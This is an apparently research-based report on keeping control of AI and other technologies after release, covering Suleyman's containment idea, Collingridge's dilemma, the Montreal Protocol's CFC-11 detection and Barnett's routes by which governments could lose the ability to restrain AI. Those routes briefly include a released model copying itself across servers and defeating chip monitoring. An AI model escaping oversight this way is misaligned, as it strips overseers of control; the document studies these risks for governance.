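# Keeping control of powerful technologies after release: stopping uses, redirecting research and denying access

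## What does it mean to contain a technology?

Containment of a technology is a society's ability to keep control of it by limiting how people use it, steering its development and, in an extreme case, shutting it down. The word has older meanings in diplomacy and laboratory safety, but its use for technology in general owes most to Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010 and later became chief executive of Microsoft AI. It is the central term of *The Coming Wave* (2023), his book with the writer and publisher Michael Bhaskar about AI and synthetic biology, which is the design and redesign of living organisms. Suleyman, who narrates the book in the first person, builds and sells one of the technologies he wants to contain, and he admits that his background biases his view of how important the subject is.

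Suleyman (2025), in *From the Page*, an excerpt that the book's publisher put online, defines containment as "the overarching ability to control, limit, and, if need be, close down technologies", and adds that this must hold "at any stage of their development or deployment". The glossary in Suleyman and Bhaskar also lists monitoring, which makes sense because people can't limit something they haven't noticed. In a Marketplace interview, *It's imperative and nearly impossible to contain artificial intelligence, expert says* (2023), Suleyman said that people should always be able to slow a technology down or stop it completely.

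Taken literally, containing a technology is an enormous demand. No government could shut down electricity, for example. But Suleyman and Bhaskar also use containment in a narrower sense, which they call meaningful control. They write that in most cases this means being able to stop a particular use of a technology, change the direction of research, or keep harmful people and groups from getting access to it.

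A ban on AI in election campaigns, which Suleyman favoured in Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023), is an example of stopping a use. Under such a ban, people could still use the same AI models to draft letters and write software, but not to campaign.

Gain-of-function research provides an example of changing a research direction. In this work, virologists alter a virus to study it, sometimes making it more dangerous. Boston recounts in *The Coming Wave*, a reader's summary of the book of the same title, that the United States halted this research for a few years and then allowed it again. Virology as a whole continued during the halt.

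On 7 October 2022, the United States put export controls on advanced semiconductors, the chips on which AI runs, to keep them from China. This is the book's best-known case of denying access. Washington decided that China counted as a harmful actor, a label Beijing doesn't accept. Using any lever of this kind (a lever being a practical means of control, such as a ban, a recall, a funding condition, an export licence or a check on customers) requires a similar judgement.

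In all three examples the technology survives. That is easy to lose sight of, because the word "containment" suggests something more drastic.

### Neighbouring ideas

The word "containment" recalls the Cold War, when the American diplomat George Kennan wanted to keep the Soviet Union behind its borders by military, economic and cultural pressure. Suleyman (2024) invites the comparison in the subtitle of *Containment for AI*. He takes from Kennan the idea of a broad programme in which laws, treaties, companies and public opinion all have to support the same goal for decades. He rejects the rest of Kennan's approach, and seeks a balance between humans and their tools rather than between rival powers. The distinction is less clear in practice than he suggests, since the chip controls he offers as a model are a measure by one great power against another.

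Engineers also use "containment" for the boundaries around a single AI system. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a paper of October 2026, applies the word to a system's permissions, network access, tools and freedom to act, and treats governance as a separate matter. It adds that these boundaries can prove inadequate even without a technical escape, because operators grant a system broad access for convenience or users act on what it tells them. That point also applies to containment in the wider sense. Suleyman thinks the image of a sealed box fits only extreme cases, such as rogue malware or an engineered pathogen, and otherwise prefers to speak of guardrails.

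Suleyman (2023), in *AI can be an extraordinary force for good*, says most people he talks to assume that containment just means regulation, and they point to cars, planes and medicines. He agrees that regulation is essential, but says it doesn't stop accidents or people determined to do harm, replace the money companies would forgo, or address a state's fear of falling behind a rival. He adds that governments tend to regulate the last wave of technology. Yet he told Axios that today's very safe aircraft are a success of containment, and he credited a strict licensing regime. His argument is therefore that regulation worked for aircraft but will fall short for technologies that spread faster and have far more uses.

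Suleyman writes that the aim is to keep the technology safe and controlled, not to ban it entirely. This seems to conflict with his definition of containment, which includes closing technologies down. The two are consistent if society keeps the power to close technologies down but rarely uses it, and he does say that humanity should remain capable, "at the limit, of saying no".

Containment also differs from alignment, the effort to give an AI system goals and values that its makers would endorse. Suleyman and Bhaskar point out that developers would have to solve alignment again for every sufficiently powerful AI, wherever anyone builds one. One company's aligned model doesn't limit what another company trains, and a model that does what its user wants can still be dangerous if the user is a criminal. Containment concerns the people and institutions around an AI system at least as much as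 the system itself, which is part of why it raises political questions that alignment mostly doesn't.

Suleyman uses "meaningful control" to mean a society's ability to stop, steer or withhold a whole line of technology. A similar phrase in arms-control talks, "meaningful human control", means a person's control over what a weapon does. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, trace that phrase's prominence to a British campaign group that wanted the law to require such control over each attack. A country could meet that requirement in every attack its forces carry out and still have no way to keep the same weapons from anyone else.

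### From "not possible" to "must be possible"

The first chapter of *The Coming Wave* is called "Containment Is Not Possible" and the thirteenth is called "Containment Must Be Possible". Most of the book supports the first claim.

Suleyman argues that almost every foundational technology has become cheaper and easier to use and has then spread widely. He expects AI and synthetic biology to do the same, only faster, because of four features. Their effects are asymmetric, so a small group can do damage on a scale that once took an army; they improve very quickly; they have many uses; and they increasingly act without a human operator. Suleyman turns such features into a checklist of what makes a technology easier or harder to contain. Rivalry between states, very large profits, and a research culture that publishes its results also drive these technologies forward, and no one controls these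 incentives.

Much of the argument's emotional force comes from a university seminar Suleyman attended shortly before the COVID-19 pandemic. A professor explained that the price of machines for making DNA had fallen to a few tens of thousands of dollars, and concluded that a single person probably already had the capacity to kill a billion people. Suleyman and Bhaskar neither name the professor nor give the reasoning behind the number, so the story is weak evidence for such a precise claim. The fall in the price of the equipment is better established, and the argument needs only that. If the means of mass harm keep getting cheaper, their price will eventually exclude almost no one.

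This leads to what Suleyman calls the dilemma. If the technologies are left open, somebody will eventually cause a catastrophe, by malice or by accident. Preventing that with certainty would require governments to watch everyone all the time. He thinks the surveillance would arrive gradually. Each smaller disaster would bring calls for control, and each new control would weaken the checks on those who exercise it, so the next one would meet less resistance. A cataclysm would speed up this process.

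A third way out would be to stop. Suleyman doubts that a moratorium (an agreed or ordered halt, usually for a limited time or until certain conditions hold) could work, because he can't see a state or a company giving up so much power while its rivals keep theirs. He also thinks a successful halt would be dangerous, because societies without new technology lose the capacity to solve their problems and tend to collapse. This sweeping claim may hold for a halt to technology in general, but it hardly applies to a much smaller pause, such as one on a single class of AI models or one kind of virus experiment.

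The remaining option is a "narrow path" between openness and closure, which people would have to follow indefinitely. P2P Foundation's *Technological Containtment* reproduces a passage in which Suleyman accepts that limiting proliferation means "real censorship, possibly well beyond national borders". He says he isn't always sure where the balance lies, but he is sure that complete openness leads off the path.

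The two chapter titles can be reconciled by reading "not possible" as a forecast that assumes the world goes on as it is, and "must be possible" as a statement of what people need. But needing containment doesn't make it possible, so the second title is convincing only if there is a good plan behind it. Suleyman knows of partial successes, such as the phasing-out of chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, but he doesn't count them as containment proper because none of them arrested the spread of a general-purpose technology. Nearly every effort fails by that standard, though by his own three capabilities the phase-out succeeded at stopping harmful uses, even if he thinks the control gained by all such efforts is precarious. A reader can therefore accept that nobody will arrest the spread of AI and still think that many of its uses, research directions and users can be controlled.

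Suleyman and Bhaskar's plan has ten steps, which range from engineering to world politics. The steps can be sorted loosely by whether they help to stop uses, redirect research or deny access, though this sorting isn't Suleyman's. Technical safety includes work on an off switch, so it mainly helps to stop uses. Audits help with all three because they show what a system does, and Suleyman and Bhaskar pair them with identity checks on customers, which deny access. Choke points also deny access, and they gain time. Three steps mostly affect the direction of research: getting critics to become makers, getting businesses to pursue a purpose besides profit, and building a culture in which scientists admit failures and pause before publishing. Governments can use licences for all three purposes, alliances extend the same powers across borders, and popular movements create pressure for action. The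 last step, coherence, is simply to make the other nine work together. In *AI's Wave*, a 2024 review in *Issues in Science and Technology*, Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs call many of the proposals naive.

### Four conditions of control

A list of steps doesn't tell anyone whether a given lever works. A ban that no one can enforce isn't control, and neither is an off switch that no one has permission to press. The following test is this report's own, and Suleyman doesn't use it. A lever gives control over an activity if

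1. someone can see the activity,
2. that person or body has a means to act on it,
3. they have the authority to act, and
4. they can act before the harm is done.

Others have arrived at similar lists. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) defines control over AI as the capacity of identifiable people and institutions to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and prevent the action while that can still change the outcome. The paper separates technical control, which concerns whether a system can be stopped, from institutional control, which concerns whether anyone has the information, authority, independence and time to decide that it should be. Its example of a gap between the two is outside evaluators of AI models, who can look and warn but can't stop anything. For weapons, Project Ploughshares' *Meaningful human control and AI-enabled warfare* calls for accurate information and the opportunity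 for timely intervention, among other things. Both documents also require accountability. The four conditions test only whether control is available. Leaving out accountability is a real limitation, because a regulator could meet all four conditions and still choose to do nothing.

The recall of a faulty car shows how the conditions work. Suppose a carmaker sells a model whose brakes wear out dangerously early. A regulator learns of the problem from garages, drivers' complaints and reports of a few crashes. The maker has a means to act, because a register links each car to an owner and dealers can fit a new part. The law lets the regulator order the recall. Because the brakes fail at different times, most of the cars are still intact when the recall letters go out. All four conditions hold, and the recall mostly works, although some owners ignore the letter, some cars have gone abroad, and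 it comes too late for the people in the first crashes.

A recall depends on each of these conditions. Without the register, the maker knows about the fault but can't find the cars. If the regulator may only recommend a recall, it can warn the public but can't force the maker to act. If every car fails on the same morning, the register and the legal powers are both useless, because a recall relies on small, early failures to warn of the rest. This last case matters most for the technologies that worry Suleyman. *Who Can Say No?* concludes that meaningful control over irreversible harms exists only if someone can intervene before the point of no return.

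### Release, and what comes after it

A car recall happens after release, the point at which people other than the maker can use or copy a technology. Makers tend to lose control at this point. Suleyman recounts that Thomas Edison meant his phonograph to record people's thoughts for posterity and to help the blind, and was horrified that most buyers wanted music. Release is often followed by proliferation, the spread of a technology to more and more holders, including unwanted ones. By Suleyman's figures, Europe had one printing press of Gutenberg's kind in the 1440s and about a thousand fifty years later.

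The more uses a technology has, the harder it is to stop any one of them. A dual-use technology serves both beneficial and harmful ends or, in the older and narrower sense, both civilian and military ones. The satellite navigation system GPS began as a military project, and Boston notes that consumers now use it more than armed forces do. A general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computing, has so many uses that no one can list them in advance. Suleyman calls such technologies "omni-use". Suleyman and Bhaskar cite a study that counted only twenty-four general-purpose technologies in human history. A regulator can identify the harmful use of a dual-use product, but a general-purpose technology may have harmful uses that nobody has invented yet.

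When a technology has too many uses to police, a government may look for a choke point, which is a scarce input or a narrow step in the supply chain that it can control. A Chinese state newspaper called the foreign components that Chinese industry depended on choke points some years before the United States cut off chips to China. Suleyman and Bhaskar consider large-scale cloud computing, which six companies dominate, another choke point.

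AI models are released in two forms, and few things about a model matter more for containing it than which form the developer chooses. With a hosted model, users send requests to servers that belong to the developer or a cloud company, and never hold a copy of the model. The developer can see the traffic, change the model for everyone at once, shut out a single customer, or give customers different capabilities depending on which checks they have passed (tiered access). With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the trained parameters, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, and anyone can download, run and alter them. Both forms exist at or near the frontier, meaning the most capable models of their date.

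*Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, a paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, distinguishes measures that limit harm once misuse has begun from measures that respond afterwards. A social media company can limit the harm from fake pornographic images by identifying them and blocking their spread, whatever model produced them. After someone has generated sexual images of children, the courts can punish that person and the developer can revoke their access. But the developer can revoke access only if the model is hosted. The developer of a hosted model is better placed than any carmaker issuing a recall, because a single change on the server reaches every user the same day. The developer of an open-weight model has no register of owners and cannot recall the copies.

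## Why does control get harder after release?

David Collingridge, a British historian of science, gave the best-known answer in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He wrote that people can avoid a technology's harms only if they know it has or will have harmful effects and are able to change it. He thought these two conditions were rarely met at the same time. While a technology is young, people could change it easily but don't know enough about its harms to justify the trouble. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* quotes his account of what happens later: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

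Collingridge's main example was the car (Croy, 1996, *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*). In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Suleyman notes that early enthusiasts even praised the car on environmental grounds, because it would rid the streets of horse dung. The harms are now well known, but it is very hard to change how people build and use cars.

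Control gets harder partly because, as a technology spreads, people fit other technologies around it, and then nobody can change one without changing the rest. Collingridge called this dependence "entrenchment". Taking the lead out of petrol, for instance, meant altering engines, refineries and filling stations.

Money already spent has a similar effect. Collingridge studied nuclear power, high-rise housing, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle. All had large units, long lead times, high capital costs and a need for specialised infrastructure. These traits can make a technology cheap to run once built, but they make mistakes slow and expensive to fix. Genus and Stirling also describe what Collingridge called the hedging circle. Planners who fear a power shortage build extra capacity. Consumers get used to plentiful electricity and use more of it, and the growth in demand then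 seems to prove the planners right.

People who profit from a technology also organise to defend it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, points out that the benefits of an innovation tend to be concrete, immediate and limited to particular people, while the harms are delayed and spread over everyone. Experts can entrench a technology too. In the 1930s, the findings of one dominant expert on lead resulted in a mistaken limit for safe exposure.

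### Choosing technologies that people can correct

Collingridge thought it hopeless to try to escape the dilemma by predicting better. He advised choosing technologies whose mistakes come to light quickly, do little damage in the meantime, and cost little to correct. He called such choices corrigible. In practice, this favours many small power plants over a few giant ones, low fixed costs over high ones, and several designs over one.

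Croy objects that this advice depends on a forecast that Collingridge says nobody can make. Corrigibility costs money, and deciding how much to spend on it requires predicting how bad the mistakes will be. A carmaker in 1908 couldn't have budgeted for monitoring air pollution, since it had neither the instruments nor any idea that it would need them. The mistakes might also turn out to be trivial, and a less flexible route may be better when a problem is urgent, as with the search for an AIDS cure. Croy would therefore keep some corrigible options among those under development instead of insisting on them everywhere. He also thinks that ignorance usually comes in degrees. For example, people could foresee far more about the electric car in 1990 than about the car in 1908.

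Croy is probably right about most products, because their likely errors are modest. His objection is weaker when a single error could be both enormous and permanent, because even a rough guess at the odds may justify paying for a way to undo it.

Over the past few decades, regulators have managed to control technologies after release, which would be impossible if the dilemma were literally true. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds that regulators usually acted late and then caught up. They did best where the harm occurred in a familiar way. A new engine's exhaust, for example, consists of known gases that an inspector can measure.

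Regulators also did well with civil aviation and nuclear power, even though Collingridge saw nuclear power as the clearest case of his dilemma. A few competent organisations run the equipment, and everyone fears a disaster enough to accept several layers of backup. The article compares the roughly 4,000 cancer deaths that scientists project from the Chernobyl accident with an estimated 13,200 deaths from coal-fired power in the United States in 2010 alone.

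Control was harder when scientists discovered that something already in mass use caused a new kind of harm. In the 1970s, for example, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland found that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used as refrigerants, destroy the ozone layer. The debate that followed mixed genuine scientific doubt with lobbying by the companies that stood to lose. According to the article, technologies with vague boundaries, such as AI and synthetic biology, will probably also be hard to control. Each label covers many different activities, so a rule based on the label will restrict harmless work and miss some of the dangerous work. The article also cautions that catching up late counts as success only if the damage builds slowly and people can still reverse it.

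### Four features and three incentives

Catching up late may not work for technologies with Suleyman's four features. Rapid improvement, which he calls hyper-evolution, leaves regulators less time to react. Suleyman and Bhaskar report that sequencing a human genome cost $1 billion in 2003 and under $1,000 in 2022. Over about a decade, scientists went from making fewer than a hundred strands of DNA at once to making millions, at a tenth of the price. Asymmetric impact removes the early warnings that a car recall relies on, because one person's first misuse may already be a catastrophe.

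The other two features mostly limit what people can know. The more uses a technology has, the fewer of its harms anyone can foresee, and banning it outright also stops the good uses. If a system acts autonomously and finds its own strategies, even its maker can't be sure what it will do. A review from NDU Press (2025), the publisher of the US National Defense University, stresses another factor in the book's argument, falling cost, which strengthens all four features.

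These features would matter less without the incentives that Suleyman and Bhaskar describe: state rivalry, profit and open science. China has an explicit plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and almost every country has some AI strategy. The consultancy PwC forecast that AI would add $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030. The forecast is shaky, but investors and ministers act on such numbers. Much AI code and data is already public.

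However, profit sometimes conflicts with open science, because a company that sells access to a hosted model has a commercial reason not to publish it.

These incentives also undermine the claim in Collingridge's dilemma that control is easy early on. Few people had a stake in cars in 1908, whereas the most advanced AI models have had rich backers from the start. *Silicon Sovereigns* (Chesterman, 2025) reports that industry released all but three of the dozens of significant machine learning models in Stanford University's count for 2022, although the underlying research began in publicly funded universities. In 2021 Google spent about $1.5 billion on DeepMind alone, as much as the US government allocated to all non-defence academic research on AI. Chesterman adds that states outside the European Union hesitated to pass new AI laws for fear of losing a competitive advantage.

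### How containable is a technology?

Suleyman offers nine questions for judging how hard a technology will be to contain. Some restate his four features, and others concern price, substitutes, materials and military value. He notes, for example, that fighter jets haven't become cheap the way transistors have, so fewer people can threaten anyone with a jet. He also thinks that prioritizing defensive tools such as radar over offensive ones such as the V-2 missile makes containment easier.

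The table below applies Suleyman's questions to four technologies. "Easier" means the answer makes containment easier. Suleyman applies them only to scattered examples, so the scores are this report's own, and reasonable readers might disagree with several.

| Question | Nuclear weapons | CFC refrigerants | Made-to-order DNA | Open-weight AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific or general-purpose? | Easier: one purpose | Easier: few uses | Harder: used across biology | Harder: uses beyond listing |
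| Physical or digital? | Easier: physical | Easier: physical | Mixed: a physical product made from a file | Harder: digital |
| Are price and complexity falling? | Easier: still costly and complex | Harder: cheap and simple to make | Harder: falling fast | Harder: falling fast |
| Are there safe alternatives? | Harder: no equal deterrent | Easier: other refrigerants | Harder: no real substitute | Mixed: hosted models serve many users |
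| Can a few people do great damage? | Harder: one bomb can destroy a city | Easier: harm takes millions of users | Harder: possible aid to making a pathogen | Harder: possible aid to many attacks |
| Does it act without people? | Easier: no | Easier: no | Mixed: DNA is inert, but organisms reproduce | Harder: increasingly |
| Does it give states a big advantage? | Harder: yes | Easier: no | Harder: yes, through biotechnology | Harder: yes |
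| Does it favour attack or defence? | Harder: attack | Easier: neither | Mixed: vaccines and weapons | Mixed: finds software flaws to fix or exploit |
| Are materials or skills scarce? | Easier: bomb-grade material is rare | Mixed: needs factories but no rare input | Mixed: skills are scarce, machines less so | Mixed: scarce for training, not for running |

CFCs have the most answers in favour of containment, with seven, and governments did phase them out. Made-to-order DNA and open-weight models have no clearly favourable answers.

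Five of the nine answers for nuclear weapons favour control and four don't, yet Suleyman and Bhaskar call them one of the most contained technologies in history. The four unfavourable answers explain why states want the bomb, and the five favourable ones mostly explain why so few can build it. Adding up the scores is therefore misleading, since one severe shortage of material can outweigh several strong motives. The answers for open-weight models also depend on who is training or using the model. The need for chips constrains people who train a model much more than people who download one. A hosted model is a good substitute for a student who wants help with an essay, but a poor one for a hospital that can't send its records to an outside server.

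The checklist also has no question about how many people already depend on a technology, which is central to Collingridge's argument, or about whether anyone has noticed the harm. CFCs would have scored almost as well in 1960, when nobody knew of a reason to control them.

### How governments could lose the ability to restrain AI

In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026) asks whether governments that later decide to restrain advanced AI will still be able to do it. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. He has in mind a ban on training any model with more than a set amount of computation. To enforce it, states would gather all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, restrict research that makes training more efficient, and inspect one another.

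Barnett describes fifteen ways that controlling AI could become impractical. Some involve hardware. Smuggling and ordinary sales could spread chips too widely to find, chip factories could multiply, or someone could defeat the monitoring. Others would make the limit on computation useless. Developers might learn to train one model across many small clusters, each below the size that inspectors monitor, or find methods that need far less computation. In a third group, someone might train a dangerous model, release it, or let it copy itself from server to server.

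Control also gets harder for more familiar, political reasons. People and businesses come to depend on AI, AI companies lobby against limits, states refuse inspections, and leaders are reluctant to punish violators. More countries may also become leading AI developers, so that an agreement between the United States and China no longer covers enough of the world's AI development. A war between those two countries would end negotiations.

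Barnett doesn't rank the routes, but in his abstract he singles out the spread of hardware, better algorithms and the release of dangerous models. Where he argues that the window is closing now, he also points to training across scattered clusters and companies' race to automate AI research. He classifies the routes by how reversible they are, and thinks governments could reverse three of the five political failures but only one of the ten technical ones, the defeat of chip monitoring.

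As algorithms improve, dangerous models take fewer chips to train and the training becomes easier to hide, but the rate of improvement is uncertain. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. The higher estimate comes from a blog post by a colleague at Barnett's institute. If a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today and inspectors can't find clusters of 100 chips (an illustrative figure, not Barnett's), training must become a thousand times more efficient before anyone can do it out of sight in the same time. That would take a little over six years at a factor of 3 a year and about twenty months at a factor of 60. A government could build an inspection system in six years but probably not in twenty months.

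*The Closing Window* is a reasoned forecast that relies on other people's evidence and contains no new data. The evidence for what has already happened is fairly good. A few suppliers dominate chip production, most AI computing power sits in large data centres, and smuggling is a current problem. Barnett cites a criminal case over the alleged diversion of $2.5 billion of Nvidia's AI chips to China. The evidence for what will happen next is much weaker, and Barnett calls new kinds of AI and new ways of making chips speculative. His table of which failures would cause or worsen others is based on his judgement rather than measurements.

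He also admits that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or how to tell in advance that a model will be dangerous. His evidence supports the claim that control is getting harder, but it can't show when control will end. It also concerns one demanding kind of control, a verified worldwide halt, based on an agreement that he and his colleagues had proposed earlier. Governments that could no longer verify such a halt could still punish misuse or hold companies liable.

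For now, Barnett recommends that governments accept small costs to keep their options open, which is close to Collingridge's advice. They would track chips, keep the supply chain concentrated, develop monitoring devices and require companies to report what their models can do, without halting anything. Croy's question about price applies here too, because Barnett says the costs today would be relatively small but doesn't estimate them.

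### Why nobody can recall a copy

Barnett marks five routes as almost impossible to reverse, and all five are cases of information being created or getting out. Two are advances in method, and three concern a dangerous model.

Fridges wear out, so a government can gradually reduce the number in use by stopping production, even if it never finds a single owner. But stopping the original publisher of a file achieves very little, because existing copies don't wear out and anyone who has one can make more for others. Even the trained parameters of the largest open-weight models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

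Even a model that its developer never released is hard to get rid of. Training a frontier model spreads many copies over many chips, and developers save more copies along the way. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem, because a state that had erased every copy couldn't prove it to a rival. If a developer shares a model with only a small group, the authorities might still stop it from spreading, but they would struggle to confirm that nobody had passed it on.

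In Collingridge's terms, publishing a model is one of the least corrigible decisions possible. If a developer is too cautious and withholds a model, it can publish it a year later, and users and researchers lose a year of benefits. If it publishes too soon, it can warn people and offer a safer version, but it can't take back the first one.

Governments can still try to control what people need in order to use the information. Causing harm with a DNA sequence requires making the molecule and having the skill to work with it, and running a model requires chips. But running a model takes far less hardware than training one. Barnett says that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but that a single cluster of only a few can then run it. A government that could once have monitored a limited number of large data centres would have to look for clusters small enough to fit in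 an office.

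## Can a harmful use be stopped once a product is widespread?

Governments have sometimes ended a harmful use of a product long after millions of people had come to rely on the product. Someone first has to show that the use does harm. Governments then make a rule against it, and manufacturers develop substitutes so that people can obey the rule without giving up what the product did for them. Next, governments cut off trade with places that haven't adopted the rule, because otherwise production moves there. Finally, someone has to detect and punish breaches. The order varies, and a promising substitute often comes before the rule and makes it politically possible.

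A ban on a product is easier to enforce than a ban on one use of it. Once a government has banned leaded petrol, a filling station that sells it is clearly breaking the law. The ban on AI in election campaigns that Suleyman favoured would be harder to enforce, because an inspector who found an AI model on a party's computers would still have to find out what the staff did with it. The European Union's list of prohibited AI practices has the same difficulty, because most of the software behind those practices stays on sale.

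### CFCs: the Montreal Protocol

CFCs were once standard in fridges, aerosol cans and insulating foam. In September 1987, thirteen years after Molina and Rowland warned about the ozone layer, governments signed a treaty to control CFCs, the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*. In its current amended form, the treaty first froze each country's consumption of the main CFCs at the 1986 level. Richer countries then had to cut consumption to a quarter of that level by 1994 and to zero by 1996, apart from uses that the members agreed were essential. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year had ten more years to comply. Factories in richer countries could keep making limited amounts for them, but that allowance shrank in steps and ended in 2010.

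Governments agreed to only part of this in 1987. The treaty lets its members speed up the cuts by a two-thirds vote that includes most of the developing countries voting and most of the others. The decision then binds every member, normally after six months, without new ratification. Governments could therefore start with a modest rule and tighten it as the evidence and the substitutes improved. They didn't have to know the full harm before they acted, which avoids part of Collingridge's dilemma.

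The treaty also restricted trade with countries that did not join. Members had to ban imports of CFCs from non-members from 1990 and exports to them from 1993. They also had to discourage exports of the technology for making CFCs, and stop subsidising such exports. A country that refused to join would lose customers and suppliers unless it could show that it was obeying the rules anyway. Every country eventually joined, which is rare for a treaty, according to *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, from the UN's weather agency, WMO.

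Poorer countries had a good reason to refuse, since they had done little of the damage and would have to pay for new equipment. The treaty acknowledges that their compliance depends on money and technology from richer members. The Multilateral Fund pays the extra cost of switching. Its total income up to May 2025 was about $5.06 billion, of which it had allocated about $4.46 billion (Multilateral Fund, 2025). The Fund has approved 10,584 projects and helped 144 developing countries, according to its report *Pioneering environmental change*.

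The Fund's guidelines for its current work include help with new machinery, patents and the training of technicians and customs officers. When a factory closes, they also cover the owner's lost profits and compensation for the workers. Payments like these weaken the opposition that usually protects an entrenched product, because the people who would lose most from the rule get something in return.

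Many firms replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not damage the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. The Multilateral Fund puts their warming effect at between 53 and 14,800 times that of the same weight of carbon dioxide. In 2016 the members amended the treaty to reduce HFCs too, and the Fund will now pay firms that have already switched once to switch again. A substitute has to be good enough for people to accept the ban, but it may still need replacing later.

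### How air samples exposed illegal CFC production

Governments report their own CFC production to the treaty's secretariat, so a government that doesn't know about an illegal factory, or chooses to ignore it, will report zero. Atmospheric measurements provide an independent check. CFC-11, a gas used mainly to make foam, survives in the atmosphere for about half a century. If nobody makes any more of it, the only source is leakage from old foam and equipment. That leakage should shrink each year, and the concentration in the air should fall at a fairly predictable rate.

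Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, found that emissions had risen even though countries had reported almost no production since 2006. The concentration of CFC-11 in the atmosphere fell steadily from 2002 to 2012, then only about half as fast. They calculated that emissions increased from about 54,000 tonnes a year to about 67,000 in 2014–2016, a rise of 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000, or roughly a quarter.

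Two other measurements pointed to where the gas came from. The gap in concentration between the Northern and Southern Hemispheres grew by half, which suggested a northern source, because air takes time to mix across the equator. In autumn, some of the air that reaches the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii has passed over eastern Asia and carries industrial chemicals from there. After 2012, the observatory's weekly air samples with more of these chemicals also had more CFC-11, a pattern that earlier samples didn't show.

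Montzka and colleagues considered two explanations other than new production. Simulations suggested that changes in high-altitude winds, which affect how quickly CFC-11 breaks down, might account for up to half of the apparent increase in emissions. Demolition crews might also have been releasing the gas from old foam. But for that to explain the figures, the share of old CFC-11 escaping each year would have had to double over fifteen years, which the researchers thought improbable. They concluded that somebody was making CFC-11 and not reporting it.

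To find the source, scientists needed measurements taken much closer to it. They had built the early monitoring stations far from industry to sample typical background air. The University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions* reports that two newer stations, at Gosan in South Korea and on the Japanese island of Hateruma, recorded spikes of pollution when the wind came from industrial areas. The CFC-11 spikes grew after 2012. Four modelling groups then used weather data to work out where the polluted air had been.

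Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) found, in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, that CFC-11 emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, mostly in and around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase. The rest may have come from anywhere that monitoring stations couldn't observe in detail, including most of Africa, South America and southern Asia.

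Air samples can show which province emissions come from but not which factory, so someone had to look for the factories on the ground. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reports in *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China* that its 2018 investigation in China found widespread illegal use of CFC-11 by foam makers. Chinese authorities carried out inspections and closed some illegal plants.

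Global CFC-11 emissions then fell by about 18,000 tonnes, give or take 6,000, between 2018 and 2019, to about 52,000 tonnes, close to their level before the violation. Emissions from eastern China fell to about 5,000 tonnes in 2019, some 10,000 tonnes below their 2014–2017 average. Enforcement probably explains the fall, although inspectors found only small amounts of CFC-11 compared with what atmospheric measurements had indicated. Pandemic lockdowns don't explain it because they came later. Much of the illegal gas is still inside the foam made with it and will leak for decades. Estimates of this extra stock range from 90,000 to 725,000 tonnes.

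The Montreal Protocol meets the four conditions of control well but not perfectly. Scientists could detect the breach, though they took about five years to establish it. There was a means of stopping it, since officials can close a factory. The Chinese government had the authority to do so, and the other members could only press it to act. The response came in time to avoid any substantial delay in the ozone layer's recovery, because this kind of damage builds up slowly.

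Monitoring still has gaps. The Multilateral Fund announced pilot projects to improve it only in July 2026 (*Landmark decisions define the 98th meeting of the Executive Committee*, 2026), seven years after Rigby and colleagues traced the emissions.

The treaty also has a large exemption. It ended some uses of ozone-depleting chemicals but left their use as feedstock, the raw material for other chemicals, legal and uncounted. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, explain that negotiators had assumed only 0.5 per cent of this feedstock would escape. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports the study's findings that about 3.6 per cent escapes and that feedstock use grew by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024. At current rates, these emissions could delay the ozone layer's recovery at middle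 latitudes by about seven years.

Even so, the ozone layer is recovering. WMO reports that ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen about a third of the way from their peak around 2000 to their level before the ozone hole appeared. It expects the ozone layer to return to its 1980 state by about 2066 over the Antarctic and by 2040 over most of the world. The ozone hole of 2026 was the largest in a decade, but The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) attributes this to an unusually strong polar vortex. A NASA ozone scientist estimated that the hole would have been one to two million square miles larger with the chemical levels of 2000.

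### Landmines: the Ottawa treaty

The following accounts of landmines and facial recognition come from general knowledge, not from sources consulted for this report. Readers should check the dates and figures before relying on them. The facial-recognition account stops in 2025.

An anti-personnel mine explodes when a person steps on it or comes near it, whether that person is a soldier or a farmer. Mines also stay dangerous for decades after a war. In the 1990s a coalition of charities, doctors and survivors campaigned against them with the support of middle-sized countries such as Canada and Norway. Governments opened a treaty for signature in Ottawa in December 1997, and it came into force on 1 March 1999.

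The Mine Ban Treaty bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines. Members must destroy their stocks within four years and clear mined land within ten, though they can ask for more time to clear it. The ban doesn't cover mines designed for vehicles, or devices that a soldier sets off by hand. These exceptions made the treaty easier for armies to accept, since they kept other ways to block a road or defend a position.

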